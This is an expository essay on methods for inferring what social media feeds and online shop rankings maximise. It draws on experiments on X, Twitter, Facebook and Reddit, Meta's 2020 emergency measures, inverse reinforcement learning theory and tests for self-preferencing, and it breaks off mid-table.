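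Huszár and colleagues also disclose that Twitter had used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking. The company was therefore judging its work against the holdout, which is the second of the four levels of objective, but they don't say which differences it tried to increase. They also expect the experiment to underestimate the effects of ranking, because holdout users saw tweets that ranked users had shared. Some people who disliked their feed may also have left Twitter by 2020, which would make the remaining users in the two groups less alike.

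### Switching X's algorithm on and off

By 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without asking X. They recruited users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Some people switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept their existing feed.

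The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying, in standard deviations. Affective polarisation means disliking the other party's supporters more than one's own.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
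| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The first four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 25 per cent called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, though the sample was too small for a reliable comparison with Democrats.

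A result that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, so the asymmetry has to be tested directly. On an index of all the political questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching off reversed this, the other group should have moved by −0.12, but it moved by +0.02. The published figures imply that this gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

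Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the cause is whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, and those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative ones. Accounts that a person follows also appear in the chronological feed, so someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still sees posts from accounts they followed while using it. In the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never switched.

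The researchers assigned the new feeds at random, but participants had chosen their original feeds. People who seek out a chronological feed might respond differently to any change. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

In the experiment, the average post in X's ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Switching to the ranked feed raised engagement without a detectable change in well-being. This fits an objective built on predicted reactions. But general well-being is a poor measure of satisfaction with a feed, and the estimated change in well-being is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

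The conservative tilt is harder to interpret. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the ranked feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing parties in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences are not needed to explain a tilt of this kind, though Gauthier and colleagues say such effects may depend on the owner's preferences.

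### Why the null and positive results may both hold

The results of the Meta and X experiments differ less than their headlines suggest. Meta's participants had already been using the ranked feed, so they are best compared with the people who switched X's algorithm off. Neither group showed much political change, and neither study found an effect on affective polarisation. The X experiment did find effects among people who switched the algorithm on, in their opinions on current events, which may shift more easily than party loyalty.

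Differences between the platforms may matter too. X's ranking promoted conservative posts to users of all parties, while a feed that amplified both sides might have opposing effects that cancel out on average. The Meta experiment also took place at the height of an election campaign, when people were hearing about politics from many other sources.

Twitter's holdout could have directly tested the follow-list explanation, because its members had never used the ranked feed. If early exposure has lasting effects, holdout users' opinions should differ from those of ranked users, even where switching the ranking off changed nothing. But Huszár and colleagues measured only what people saw, not their opinions.

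None of these experiments shows how the ranking affects a whole country. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, quotes a warning from Guess and colleagues that their design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning the changes that would follow if everyone's feed changed and publishers adapted. Munger objects that the many cautions in their paper leave readers unable to tell where the results apply. This objection is reasonable for the political results but too pessimistic about the drop in time spent, which also appeared in other companies' long-running holdouts.

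### How Meta changed the comparison group

Facebook altered its ranking during the 2020 experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. For part of the experiment, therefore, the ordinary feed used an altered ranking.

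Bagchi and colleagues found, in a separate Meta dataset of news links, that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021 than in the rest of the surrounding year. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the difference between Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1, or 40.9 per cent lower. The earlier table gives the same difference as a 70 per cent increase. If the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the share without them would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78. That is still about 22 per cent lower than the chronological feed's share.

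Several things could change that figure. The period of lower views covered only a little over half of the experiment, which makes the correction too large. A surge of election falsehoods might have hidden part of the measures' effect, which would make the correction too small. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news sites.

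Jackson, who helped to write a leaked memo for the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021, gives more detail in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024). The memo describes 12 of the 63 measures. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by software, that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60 per cent likely to break the rules would lose 60 per cent of its distribution. Facebook withdrew this measure in early December and another, which demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November. It restored both after 6 January.

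Jackson reports that the 2023 research team stood by its methods and results, and said it had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The team's paper does say that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two members of the team, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It also says that academics who depend on a platform's own categories make their findings harder to replicate.

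The random assignment was still sound, and the experiment correctly compares a chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using that autumn. But Facebook had changed that ranking, so the result can't be applied to its ranking in a normal month. The same is true of the political findings, since an unusually clean ranked feed may have had unusual effects on attitudes.

The issue came up again in July 2026, when *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reported another experiment from the same election. The experiment reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent and found no measurable effect on attitudes. A University of Technology Sydney commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), pointed out that the control group's feeds had already gone through the emergency clean-up, so the experiment measured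 the effect of extra cleaning.

Facebook's reported reasons for ending the measures are better evidence of its objectives than any of these null results. Jackson reports that Facebook dropped some restrictions on groups after an internal study found that they reduced group growth a lot relative to the harm they prevented. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some employees have said that the company withdrew the safeguards for the sake of market growth. As with a launch decision, managers gave up some harm prevention to keep growth, though outsiders don't know how much they gained or lost.

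Bagchi and colleagues also point out that academics register their plans in advance but platforms don't announce major changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its ranking during the study. They don't claim that Meta did this. Jackson recalls that the independent observer of the project called it "independence by permission".

### Re-ranking the feed in the browser

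Allen and Tucker (2025), in *Platform-independent experiments on social media*, note that realistic experiments usually need a platform's help, which it rarely gives. They present a study of X as one way to work without that help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that intercepts the For You feed, sends it to the researchers' server and displays it in a new order about three seconds later.

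A language model picked out the political posts, checked each one for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and marked posts with at least four. The 1,256 participants used X as usual for three days. For the next seven days, the extension pushed the marked posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

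People who saw fewer of the marked posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but the researchers found no effect on emotions after the experiment. The work is compatible with the Meta results, although an expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain said it directly challenges them. A chronological feed changes thousands of things at once, some of which may offset each other, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter.

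This experiment shows what X's users would experience under a different ranking, but not what X's own ranking maximises. Its engagement measurements are more relevant to that question, because they estimate how much engagement X would lose by making the change. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on likes, reposts or visits. But people who were shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. The experiment was too small to tell these differences from chance, so it doesn't show that X could make the change without losing engagement. A real fall of one-sixth in likes would alarm a company that acts on changes of a tenth of 1 per cent.

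Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a formula that rewards likes and reposts would favour politics over other subjects without favouring hostile political posts over moderate ones.

### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced some political posts, one with posts that should interest both parties and the other with posts that break political stereotypes. The fifth added news from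 reliable sources.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Other studies could miss an effect this small. For example, Gauthier and colleagues' estimate of zero for partisanship and affective polarisation has a margin of error of about 0.035, so it doesn't rule one out.

The results for time spent bear more directly on what the platforms maximise:

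| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

If X's ranking had maximised active time on desktop computers, outsiders should not have been able to increase that time by rearranging the ranking's output. X was either aiming at something else or aiming at time and falling short. The falls on Facebook and Reddit are what we would expect from a ranking that maximises time, but rankings that maximise retention or satisfaction could also produce them.

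Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall, so a change that increases time on a platform doesn't necessarily please its users. But this result combines all three platforms, and people on X may have enjoyed the new feed more than people elsewhere. The extra time on X could also have come from people's phones, where the extension didn't work.

The participants were not typical users. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis includes only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, which makes it less likely that dropout biased the comparison between rankings. They expect that a platform would reduce polarisation more than they did, because it could also change the phone app and because creators would adapt to the new ranking.

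### Feeds with a known objective

Researchers who write the ranking themselves don't have to guess its objective. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets people use feeds built by outsiders. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment led by William Brady of Northwestern University, in which 2,000 US partisans used one of three feeds for eight weeks. The first feed ranked posts by engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and the third gave less weight to politically extreme users.

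According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement feed amplified toxic and morally charged political posts, and the third feed reduced this without making people enjoy the platform less. The researchers knew exactly what the engagement feed rewarded, so the experiment shows that rewarding engagement can amplify such posts even if nobody asks for them.

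A platform with the same distortion may have a different objective. A referee who reviewed the plan for Brady (2026) asked whether the engagement feed was meant to imitate real platforms or simply to maximise engagement. The referee also pointed out that participants would have new, anonymous accounts without their friends, so they might behave differently than they would on their usual network.

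### Legal access to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a way to obtain data without relying on the company's goodwill. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from these platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or mental health. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets.

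An investigator who wants to know what a ranking maximises therefore has to connect the question to a risk. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) suggests turning each broad risk into a scenario that names the people affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. One example is a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline contains too many posts about self-harm. With that scenario, a researcher could ask for the results of any holdout in which similar users had a simpler feed, and check whether the company kept a ranking that held users' attention but showed them more of these posts.

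Dates of ranking changes would be nearly as useful. Bagchi and colleagues could only infer when most of the 63 emergency measures took effect. A dated list would have let them separate the weeks with each measure from the weeks without it. But Article 40 covers risks in the EU, so it would help little with an American election. It also grants access to data, not control of the ranking. Researchers who want to test a feed that a company has never tried still need the company's consent, a setting like the one X offers, or a browser extension.

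## Estimating an objective from what the system shows

An investigator who has no internal data and cannot change the ranking can still record the order in which a platform shows posts. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes how to work backwards from decisions to an objective that would make them the best ones, or nearly so. For a feed, the decisions are the observed rankings, and the unknown objective is a set of ranking weights.

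The approach has worked in medicine. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2018) cites cancer therapy research that inferred how much weight a treatment plan gave to each of several medical measures. Plans built with those weights were clinically acceptable. Those researchers knew which measures mattered, but someone studying a feed has to guess which reactions the platform predicts and can't see the predictions.

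### From an order to a range of weights

If the platform scores posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, a standard statistical model of the order is

P(i above j) = σ(β·w·(p_i − p_j))

P(i above j) is the probability that post i appears above post j in one person's feed. p_i and p_j list each post's predicted probabilities, such as the chance of a like or a reply, and w lists the ranking weights. The difference between the two posts' scores is w·(p_i − p_j), which multiplies each difference in probability by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns that difference into a probability, which is 0.5 when the scores are equal. β sets how closely the order follows the scores. At β = 0 the order is random, and at very high values the higher-scoring post almost always comes first.

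In each of these two invented pairs of posts, the first post is more likely to get a like and the second a reply.

| | First post's lead in likes | First post's lead in replies | Post that ranks higher | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.12 | −0.01 | First | A reply is worth less than 12 likes |
| Pair 2 | 0.08 | −0.01 | Second | A reply is worth more than 8 likes |

In pair 1, 0.12 times the like weight must exceed 0.01 times the reply weight, so the reply weight is less than 12 times the like weight. Pair 2 gives the lower limit in the same way. The true ratio on X in August 2026 was 10, which is within this range. The auditor could not have learned anything about the ratio from a pair in which one post led on both likes and replies.

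This calculation treats each observed order as certain, but if the weights are 1 and 10 and β is 50, each of these orders has a probability of only 73 per cent under the model. The auditor therefore needs many pairs, and uses a computer to search for the weights that make the whole set of observed orders most probable. The platform's own sorting is seldom this random. In practice, β mostly reflects what the auditor doesn't know, including later adjustments to the order and errors in the estimated probabilities.

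### How errors in the probabilities shift the answer

Suppose the auditor estimates the chance of a reply from public counts of replies and views, and gets a difference of 0.02 in both pairs when the platform had predicted 0.01. The upper limit falls from 12 to 6 and the lower limit from 8 to 4. The auditor would report that a reply is worth between 4 and 6 likes, and could not detect the mistake from the data. If only the estimate for pair 1 were wrong, a reply would have to be worth less than 6 likes and more than 8, and the auditor could tell from this contradiction that something was wrong.

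Errors of this size are realistic. Li and Gao's rebuilt version of Twitter's ranker overstated replies, relative to likes, about fivefold.

Random errors usually make a reaction look less important than it is. For an ordinary linear regression with unrelated signals,

estimated weight ≈ true weight × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true differences in reply probability and E is the variance of the auditor's errors. If the two are equal, the estimated reply weight is half the true one. A reply that is really worth 10 likes would appear to be worth 5, assuming the like probabilities are accurate. The pairwise model behaves similarly. Collecting a million more pairs would only make the wrong answer look more precise. Rare reactions are harder to predict than common ones, so this error probably affects replies and reports more than likes.

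Some researchers use a simpler ranking instead of trying to reproduce the platform's. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) appeared two months before X published its current weights. Its researchers wanted to start from X's ranking but couldn't implement it, although most of the code was public. They ordered posts by number of likes instead, so their results measure improvement over a like-count feed, not over X's feed.

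### When different objectives produce the same feed

Even perfect estimates of the probabilities may not be enough to determine the objective. An objective is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available would distinguish it from the other candidates.

Some ambiguity is harmless. In the pairwise model, doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so an auditor can recover only the ratios between weights, but only those ratios affect the order. A formula that multiplies predictions also gives the same order as one that adds their logarithms.

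Correlated signals are a bigger problem. If the chance of a reply were always one-tenth of the chance of a like, a formula that counted only likes would produce the same feed as one that counted only replies. Real signals are less closely correlated, but the correlation still makes the estimates imprecise. In a linear regression with two signals, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of the estimated weights by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.95, the auditor needs about ten times as many pairs as with uncorrelated signals to get the same precision.

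Filters that outsiders can't see cause a different error. A post may be missing from a feed because it scored badly, because it never entered the candidate pool or because moderators removed it. An auditor who treats every missing post as a low scorer will attribute the effects of the filters to the ranking formula. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a similar problem, in which a robot learns from a person's choices but is wrong about which options the person had. Some of these mistakes distort the goal the robot infers, while others do no harm on average. Many formal methods avoid the problem by assuming that the available options are known. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015), for example, the observer doesn't know the objective but knows all the constraints on the agent's actions.

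Companies with different goals can also arrive at the same formula. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention, but that many ranking changes move engagement and retention in the same direction, which makes it hard to tell which one motivated a change. Similarly, Milli and colleagues, in their work on choosing weights, used data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook to calculate the weights that would best serve users. Those weights also reduced misinformation, though that was not part of the objective. Someone who saw only the resulting feed could easily have concluded that it was.

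### What the theory of reward inference proves

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the problem to choices made over time. It tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and its reward depends only on the state it is in. Even under these assumptions, many rewards fit any observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every action is then equally good.

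Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In the example with two pairs of posts, if the like weight is fixed at 1, a rule of this kind would choose a reply weight of 10, which leaves the same margin in both pairs. But the data fit a weight of 8.5 just as well, so an auditor should report the whole range of weights that fit.

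#### Rewards that no amount of behaviour can separate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what remains ambiguous when the data are unlimited. One of their cases bears on whether a recommender tries to form habits. Adding the following quantity to the reward at each step never changes which behaviour is optimal:

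γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ (phi) assigns a number, which can be any number, to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for a habitual user and 0 for a casual one. One recommender is rewarded only for minutes watched. A second gets the same reward plus 9 when a casual user becomes habitual, but loses 1 in each later session in which the user stays habitual and 10 if the user lapses.

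If a casual user becomes habitual and stays so, the later losses add up to 9 after discounting, which cancels the bonus. The extra terms also cancel if the user lapses. Both recommenders would therefore show the same videos, although the second has an explicit bonus for creating habits. Someone could find that bonus by reading the code but not by watching recommendations.

The ambiguity is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same answer to the investigator's question. For example, if the question is which videos people will see, the two recommenders are interchangeable.

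Other ambiguities matter when circumstances change. Suppose half of all clicks on every video lead to a like. A reward of 1 per click then has the same average value as a reward of 2 per click that leads to a like. If a redesigned button raises the share of clicks that lead to likes to 80 per cent, but only for music videos, a click on a music video is worth an average of 1.6 under the second reward and still 1 under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward can fit all the behaviour in one environment and still give almost no information about the right reward values in another. The proof depends on letting the reward vary with what happens after the action, as the second reward does here.

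Noisy choices can reveal more about an objective than perfect ones. A perfect judge shows only which of two options is better, while how often a noisy judge prefers one can show how much better it is. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. In an audit of a feed, much of the noise comes from errors in the auditor's own estimates, so the frequencies may reflect those errors more than the platform's objective.

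#### Agents that may not be rational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the agent pursues its goal competently. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour.

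By this argument, a feed full of angry posts could come from a system whose objective is anger and which is good at finding it, one whose objective is calm but which consistently misidentifies which posts are calm, or one that has no objective and follows a fixed rule. More observations can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of the behaviour and the environment.

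Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour isn't enough to identify the goal behind it, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same complexity with the opposite goal. They regard this as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". To infer what someone wants, an observer needs an assumption that the observations can't supply.

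The result is much less of a problem when we are estimating a scoring formula. Published code and engineering papers show that ranking software sorts posts from highest to lowest score, so we already know a lot about the planner. We can also check this by reading the code, which nobody can do with a human mind.

A formula that rewards interest could produce the same feed as one that rewards anger if the prediction model misclassifies anger as interest. Studying the feed therefore can't always distinguish the two formulas, and it can't show whether managers wanted the feed's effects or misjudged them.

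#### When the assumed formula has the wrong shape

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity from misspecification, where the observer has the wrong model of how goals lead to behaviour. They think that observers of people can never fully avoid misspecification. The risk is smaller for platforms, but it still exists.

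Suppose a ranker multiplies the chance of a like by the chance of a reply, but an auditor assumes that it adds them. For posts with about a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, a small rise in the chance of a reply raises the score 10 times as much as an equal rise in the chance of a like. If the chance of a like is about 0.30 instead, it raises the score 30 times as much. If the first group of posts is about politics and the second about sport, the auditor might report that the platform gives replies more weight in sport, even though it uses one formula for everything. Estimating the relative weight of replies and likes separately for posts with high and low chances of a like, within each subject, would help expose the mistake.

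### Why the posts on display mislead

The posts people see on a platform have already been selected by its ranking. Cunningham points out that if the ranking penalises low quality, engagement and quality can be negatively related among the displayed posts even when they are unrelated in the pool of available posts. People often argue that a platform rewards low-quality content, citing the higher engagement of the low-quality posts they see, but a ranking that penalises low quality can produce the same pattern.

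A hypothetical platform has a pool of 400 posts. It gives each post one point if it is engaging and one if it is high quality, and it shows every post with at least one point.

| | Engaging | Not engaging | Share that is engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, in the pool | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Low quality, in the pool | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| High quality, on display | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Low quality, on display | 100 | 0 | 100% |

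A low-quality post can appear only if it is engaging. Quality and engagement are uncorrelated in the pool, but this selection gives them a correlation of −0.5 among the posts on display. An outsider might conclude that the platform favours low-quality posts, even though its formula rewards quality as much as engagement.

Selection can distort the estimated weights too. Suppose the auditor can work out the scores of the displayed posts but cannot measure their quality. The engaging posts on display average 1.5 points and the others average 1, so engagement appears to be worth half a point. Comparing all 400 posts would have given its true value of one point.

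This problem affects some well-known evidence. A leaked Facebook analysis from 2019 found that low-quality content had higher predicted engagement, but Cunningham writes that the document doesn't make clear whether it covers the available content or only what people saw.

The negative relationship may still be real. Many participants in the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found it in their own work. A plausible explanation is that honest publishers choose the most clickable headlines from the true ones, while dishonest publishers choose from all possible headlines, so the most clickable headlines will be false more often than average.

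To avoid the selection problem, an auditor needs a sample of posts that the ranking could have shown but didn't. Epstein and colleagues had a partial sample of this kind, the posts from accounts that each user followed.

### What interventions, policy changes and documents add

Engagement is partly a result of rank, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of engagement on rank. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit posts in different orders and asked which ones they would like to read. The odds that someone would choose a post were about 40 per cent lower when it was in sixth to tenth place than when it was at the top, although participants rarely said that position had influenced them. An auditor who finds that top posts have more comments may therefore be seeing an effect of their position.

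An auditor who controls some of the inputs can separate some signals that are usually correlated. For example, one group of matched accounts could like posts on a topic without replying, while another replies without liking. Because the auditor sets both signals, neither depends on how other users respond to a post's position in the feed.

Changes outside the auditor's control can help too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments helps identify that reward. For a feed, an election or a major sporting event could provide a different environment, since it changes what people post and how they react but may leave the ranking formula unchanged.

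When a platform changes its formula, feeds from before and after the change need to be analysed separately. Pooling feeds from both sides of X's July 2026 boost for mutual follows, for example, would have produced a formula that X never used, an average of the old and new ones. Comparing the two periods could have suggested whether the boost depended on replies.

An auditor can learn from documents which reactions the platform predicts, whether it adds or multiplies them, and which filters it applies. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other can't. Recorded feeds and launch records are likely to complement each other in this way, because feeds can narrow down the ratios in the formula, while launch records can show whether the company was using the formula to raise retention or something else.

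Researchers could also test the method on X, which has published its weights. They could record feeds, estimate the weights as if they were secret, and compare the estimates with the code from the same week. If the method failed this test, there would be little reason to trust it on platforms that don't publish their weights.

### The audit of Reddit's r/popular feed

Reddit's r/popular feed lists trending posts from across the site in the same order for everyone. It is unusually easy to study because there are no personal predictions to estimate and many of the likely inputs, such as votes and comments, are public. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes for about 11 months from March 2022, then analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts.

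One of their models estimated the odds that a post near the top would still be there two minutes later. The odds are the chance that it stays divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table shows how doubling each quantity changes the odds when the others stay the same.

| | Staying in the top 50 | Staying in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total comments | +92% | +84% |
| Comments in the last ten minutes | +19% | +28% |
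| Votes in the last ten minutes | +161% | +75% |
| Age of the post | −39% | −43% |
| Share of comments that were toxic or removed | +3% | +17% |
| Upvotes minus downvotes | −48% | −57% |

Most of these figures are what we would expect from a feed that ranks by recent activity. The last row is strange because it implies that more net upvotes push a post off the page. Chan and colleagues also find this counterintuitive and suspect that net upvotes are correlated with something they didn't measure.

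Slowing growth may explain this. If two posts have the same number of recent votes, the one with more votes in total is growing more slowly for its size. Doubling both recent votes and net upvotes raises the odds of staying in the top 50 by 36 per cent, which fits this explanation. But it lowers the odds of staying in the top 10 by 26 per cent, so slowing growth can't fully explain the result. Selection may also contribute. A post that reached the top 10 with few upvotes probably had some other advantage that the researchers couldn't see and that would also help keep it there.

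Older code gives another reason to doubt that the table reveals Reddit's weights. Reddit published its code until 2017, and Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, reproduces the formula for the default ranking within each community:

s = sign(u)·log₁₀(max(|u|, 1)) − a / 45,000

Here u is upvotes minus downvotes and a is the post's age in seconds. Ten times as many net upvotes make up for 12.5 hours of age. In this formula, net upvotes always help and comments don't count, which is almost the opposite of the audit's result. Reddit may have used a very different formula for r/popular by 2022, or comments may have predicted a post's survival only because they reflected interest that the other measures missed.

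The models also leave most of the movement unexplained. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the models of staying near the top scored between 0.23 and 0.29, and a separate model of whether posts moved up or down scored 0.04. The audit is therefore good evidence about which posts tended to last on r/popular, but weak evidence about the ranking formula.

Chan and colleagues say that the result for toxic and removed comments neither shows that Reddit designed the ranking to promote such material nor rules it out. Posts near the top also attracted a slightly larger share of these comments, so a high rank could be causing the comments rather than the comments raising the rank.

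Moehring knew the formula for Reddit's older rankings but couldn't reproduce them exactly, because Reddit added random noise to the displayed vote counts to discourage manipulation and sometimes served slightly out-of-date copies of votes and rankings. Moehring used the formula to find neighbouring posts with almost equal scores, where small differences decided which came first. Moving from second to first place gave a post 43.6 per cent more comments in the following period. This is further evidence that comments are partly a result of rank, and that the audit may overstate how much comments affect rank.

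Moehring then used the results to estimate how other objectives would affect engagement in Reddit's main politics community. A personalised ranking that maximised engagement with credible publishers would reduce total engagement by 5 per cent, compared with one that maximised total engagement. A milder version would raise such publishers' share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points and reduce total engagement by 2 per cent. If a company with similar estimates turned down the milder version, an investigator would learn something about how much it values credible news.

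Other researchers have used similar tools to answer different questions. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from the behaviour of Reddit users, so it shows nothing about what Reddit's ranking maximises. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) proposes an audit that tests whether a platform's feeds differ from reference feeds by more than a permitted amount, without inferring an objective. The platform has to supply both kinds of feed, and the audit still requires an assumption about how the platform generates them.

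The r/popular audit is also becoming dated. heise online's *More personalization* reports that Reddit used to show the feed to new accounts by default but now plans to make it less prominent and favour personalised posts. It quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying that "r/popular sucks". Anyone who audits the replacement will have to estimate how each user would react to each post, which was not necessary for auditing r/popular.

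## Testing shops and search engines for self-preference and profit

Social networks mostly rank posts that other people wrote, but Amazon's search results include its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside competing products. Google shows its own shopping and travel services near links to rival sites. Both companies also sell places on the results page. They therefore have a direct financial interest in which item comes first. Critics accuse them of self-preferencing, which means giving their own items better positions than comparable ones from rivals.

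The hard part is choosing a fair comparison. Auditors of a social feed can compare it with chronological order, but a shop has no obvious neutral order. If an own-brand battery ranks first, the company may be favouring it, or the battery may be cheap and well reviewed.

A shop could rank its unpaid results without favouritism and still push the best product down the page by selling more ads above it. An investigator therefore needs to record which results are paid for, then analyse the unpaid results and the whole page separately.

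### How a profit term can favour own brands

A formula can favour a shop's own products without any term for who made them. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, consider a shop that ranks products by its own expected income. In simplified form, the score is

score = c × p × q

where c is the share of the price that the shop keeps, p is the price and q is the chance that a shopper buys the product. Here are two kettles with invented numbers:

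| | Price | Share the shop keeps | Chance of a sale | Sales value per shopper | Shop's income per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's kettle | $40 | 15% | 5% | $2.00 | $0.30 |
| Own-brand kettle | $30 | 30% | 4% | $1.20 | $0.36 |

The rival's kettle is more popular and brings in more money overall, but the shop earns more by ranking its own first. If the shop kept the same share of every price, c would not affect the order and the rival's kettle would rank first.

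Reimers and Waldfogel call a ranking biased if favouring some products leaves shoppers and sellers as a group worse off than they could have been. By that standard, ranking by income is biased here. An auditor who found the own-brand kettle on top would still not know whether it was raised by a profit term or by a bonus that engineers had given the company's brands. Only a profit term would also raise outside products on which the shop earns more.

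### Two tests that can disagree

Reimers and Waldfogel compare two ways of testing for bias. A matched-features test compares the positions of own and rival products that look alike to an outsider. Researchers usually fit an equation of the form

position = weighted sum of visible features + ψ × own + error

The features include price, star rating and delivery speed, and "own" is 1 for the company's products and 0 for the rest. If ψ (psi) is −4, the company's products appear four places nearer the top than their features predict.

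An equal-rank test compares how well a shop's own products and rival products sell in the same position, after allowing for price. If the shop places its own products too high, they should sell less than rival products in the same position.

In this invented example, three products have the same price. Ranking third halves a product's sales, and ranking sixth cuts them by 70 per cent.

| | Star rating | Daily sales if shown first | Figure the shop ranks by | Position | Actual daily sales |
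|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own brand | 4.5 | 120 | 100 | 3rd | 60 |
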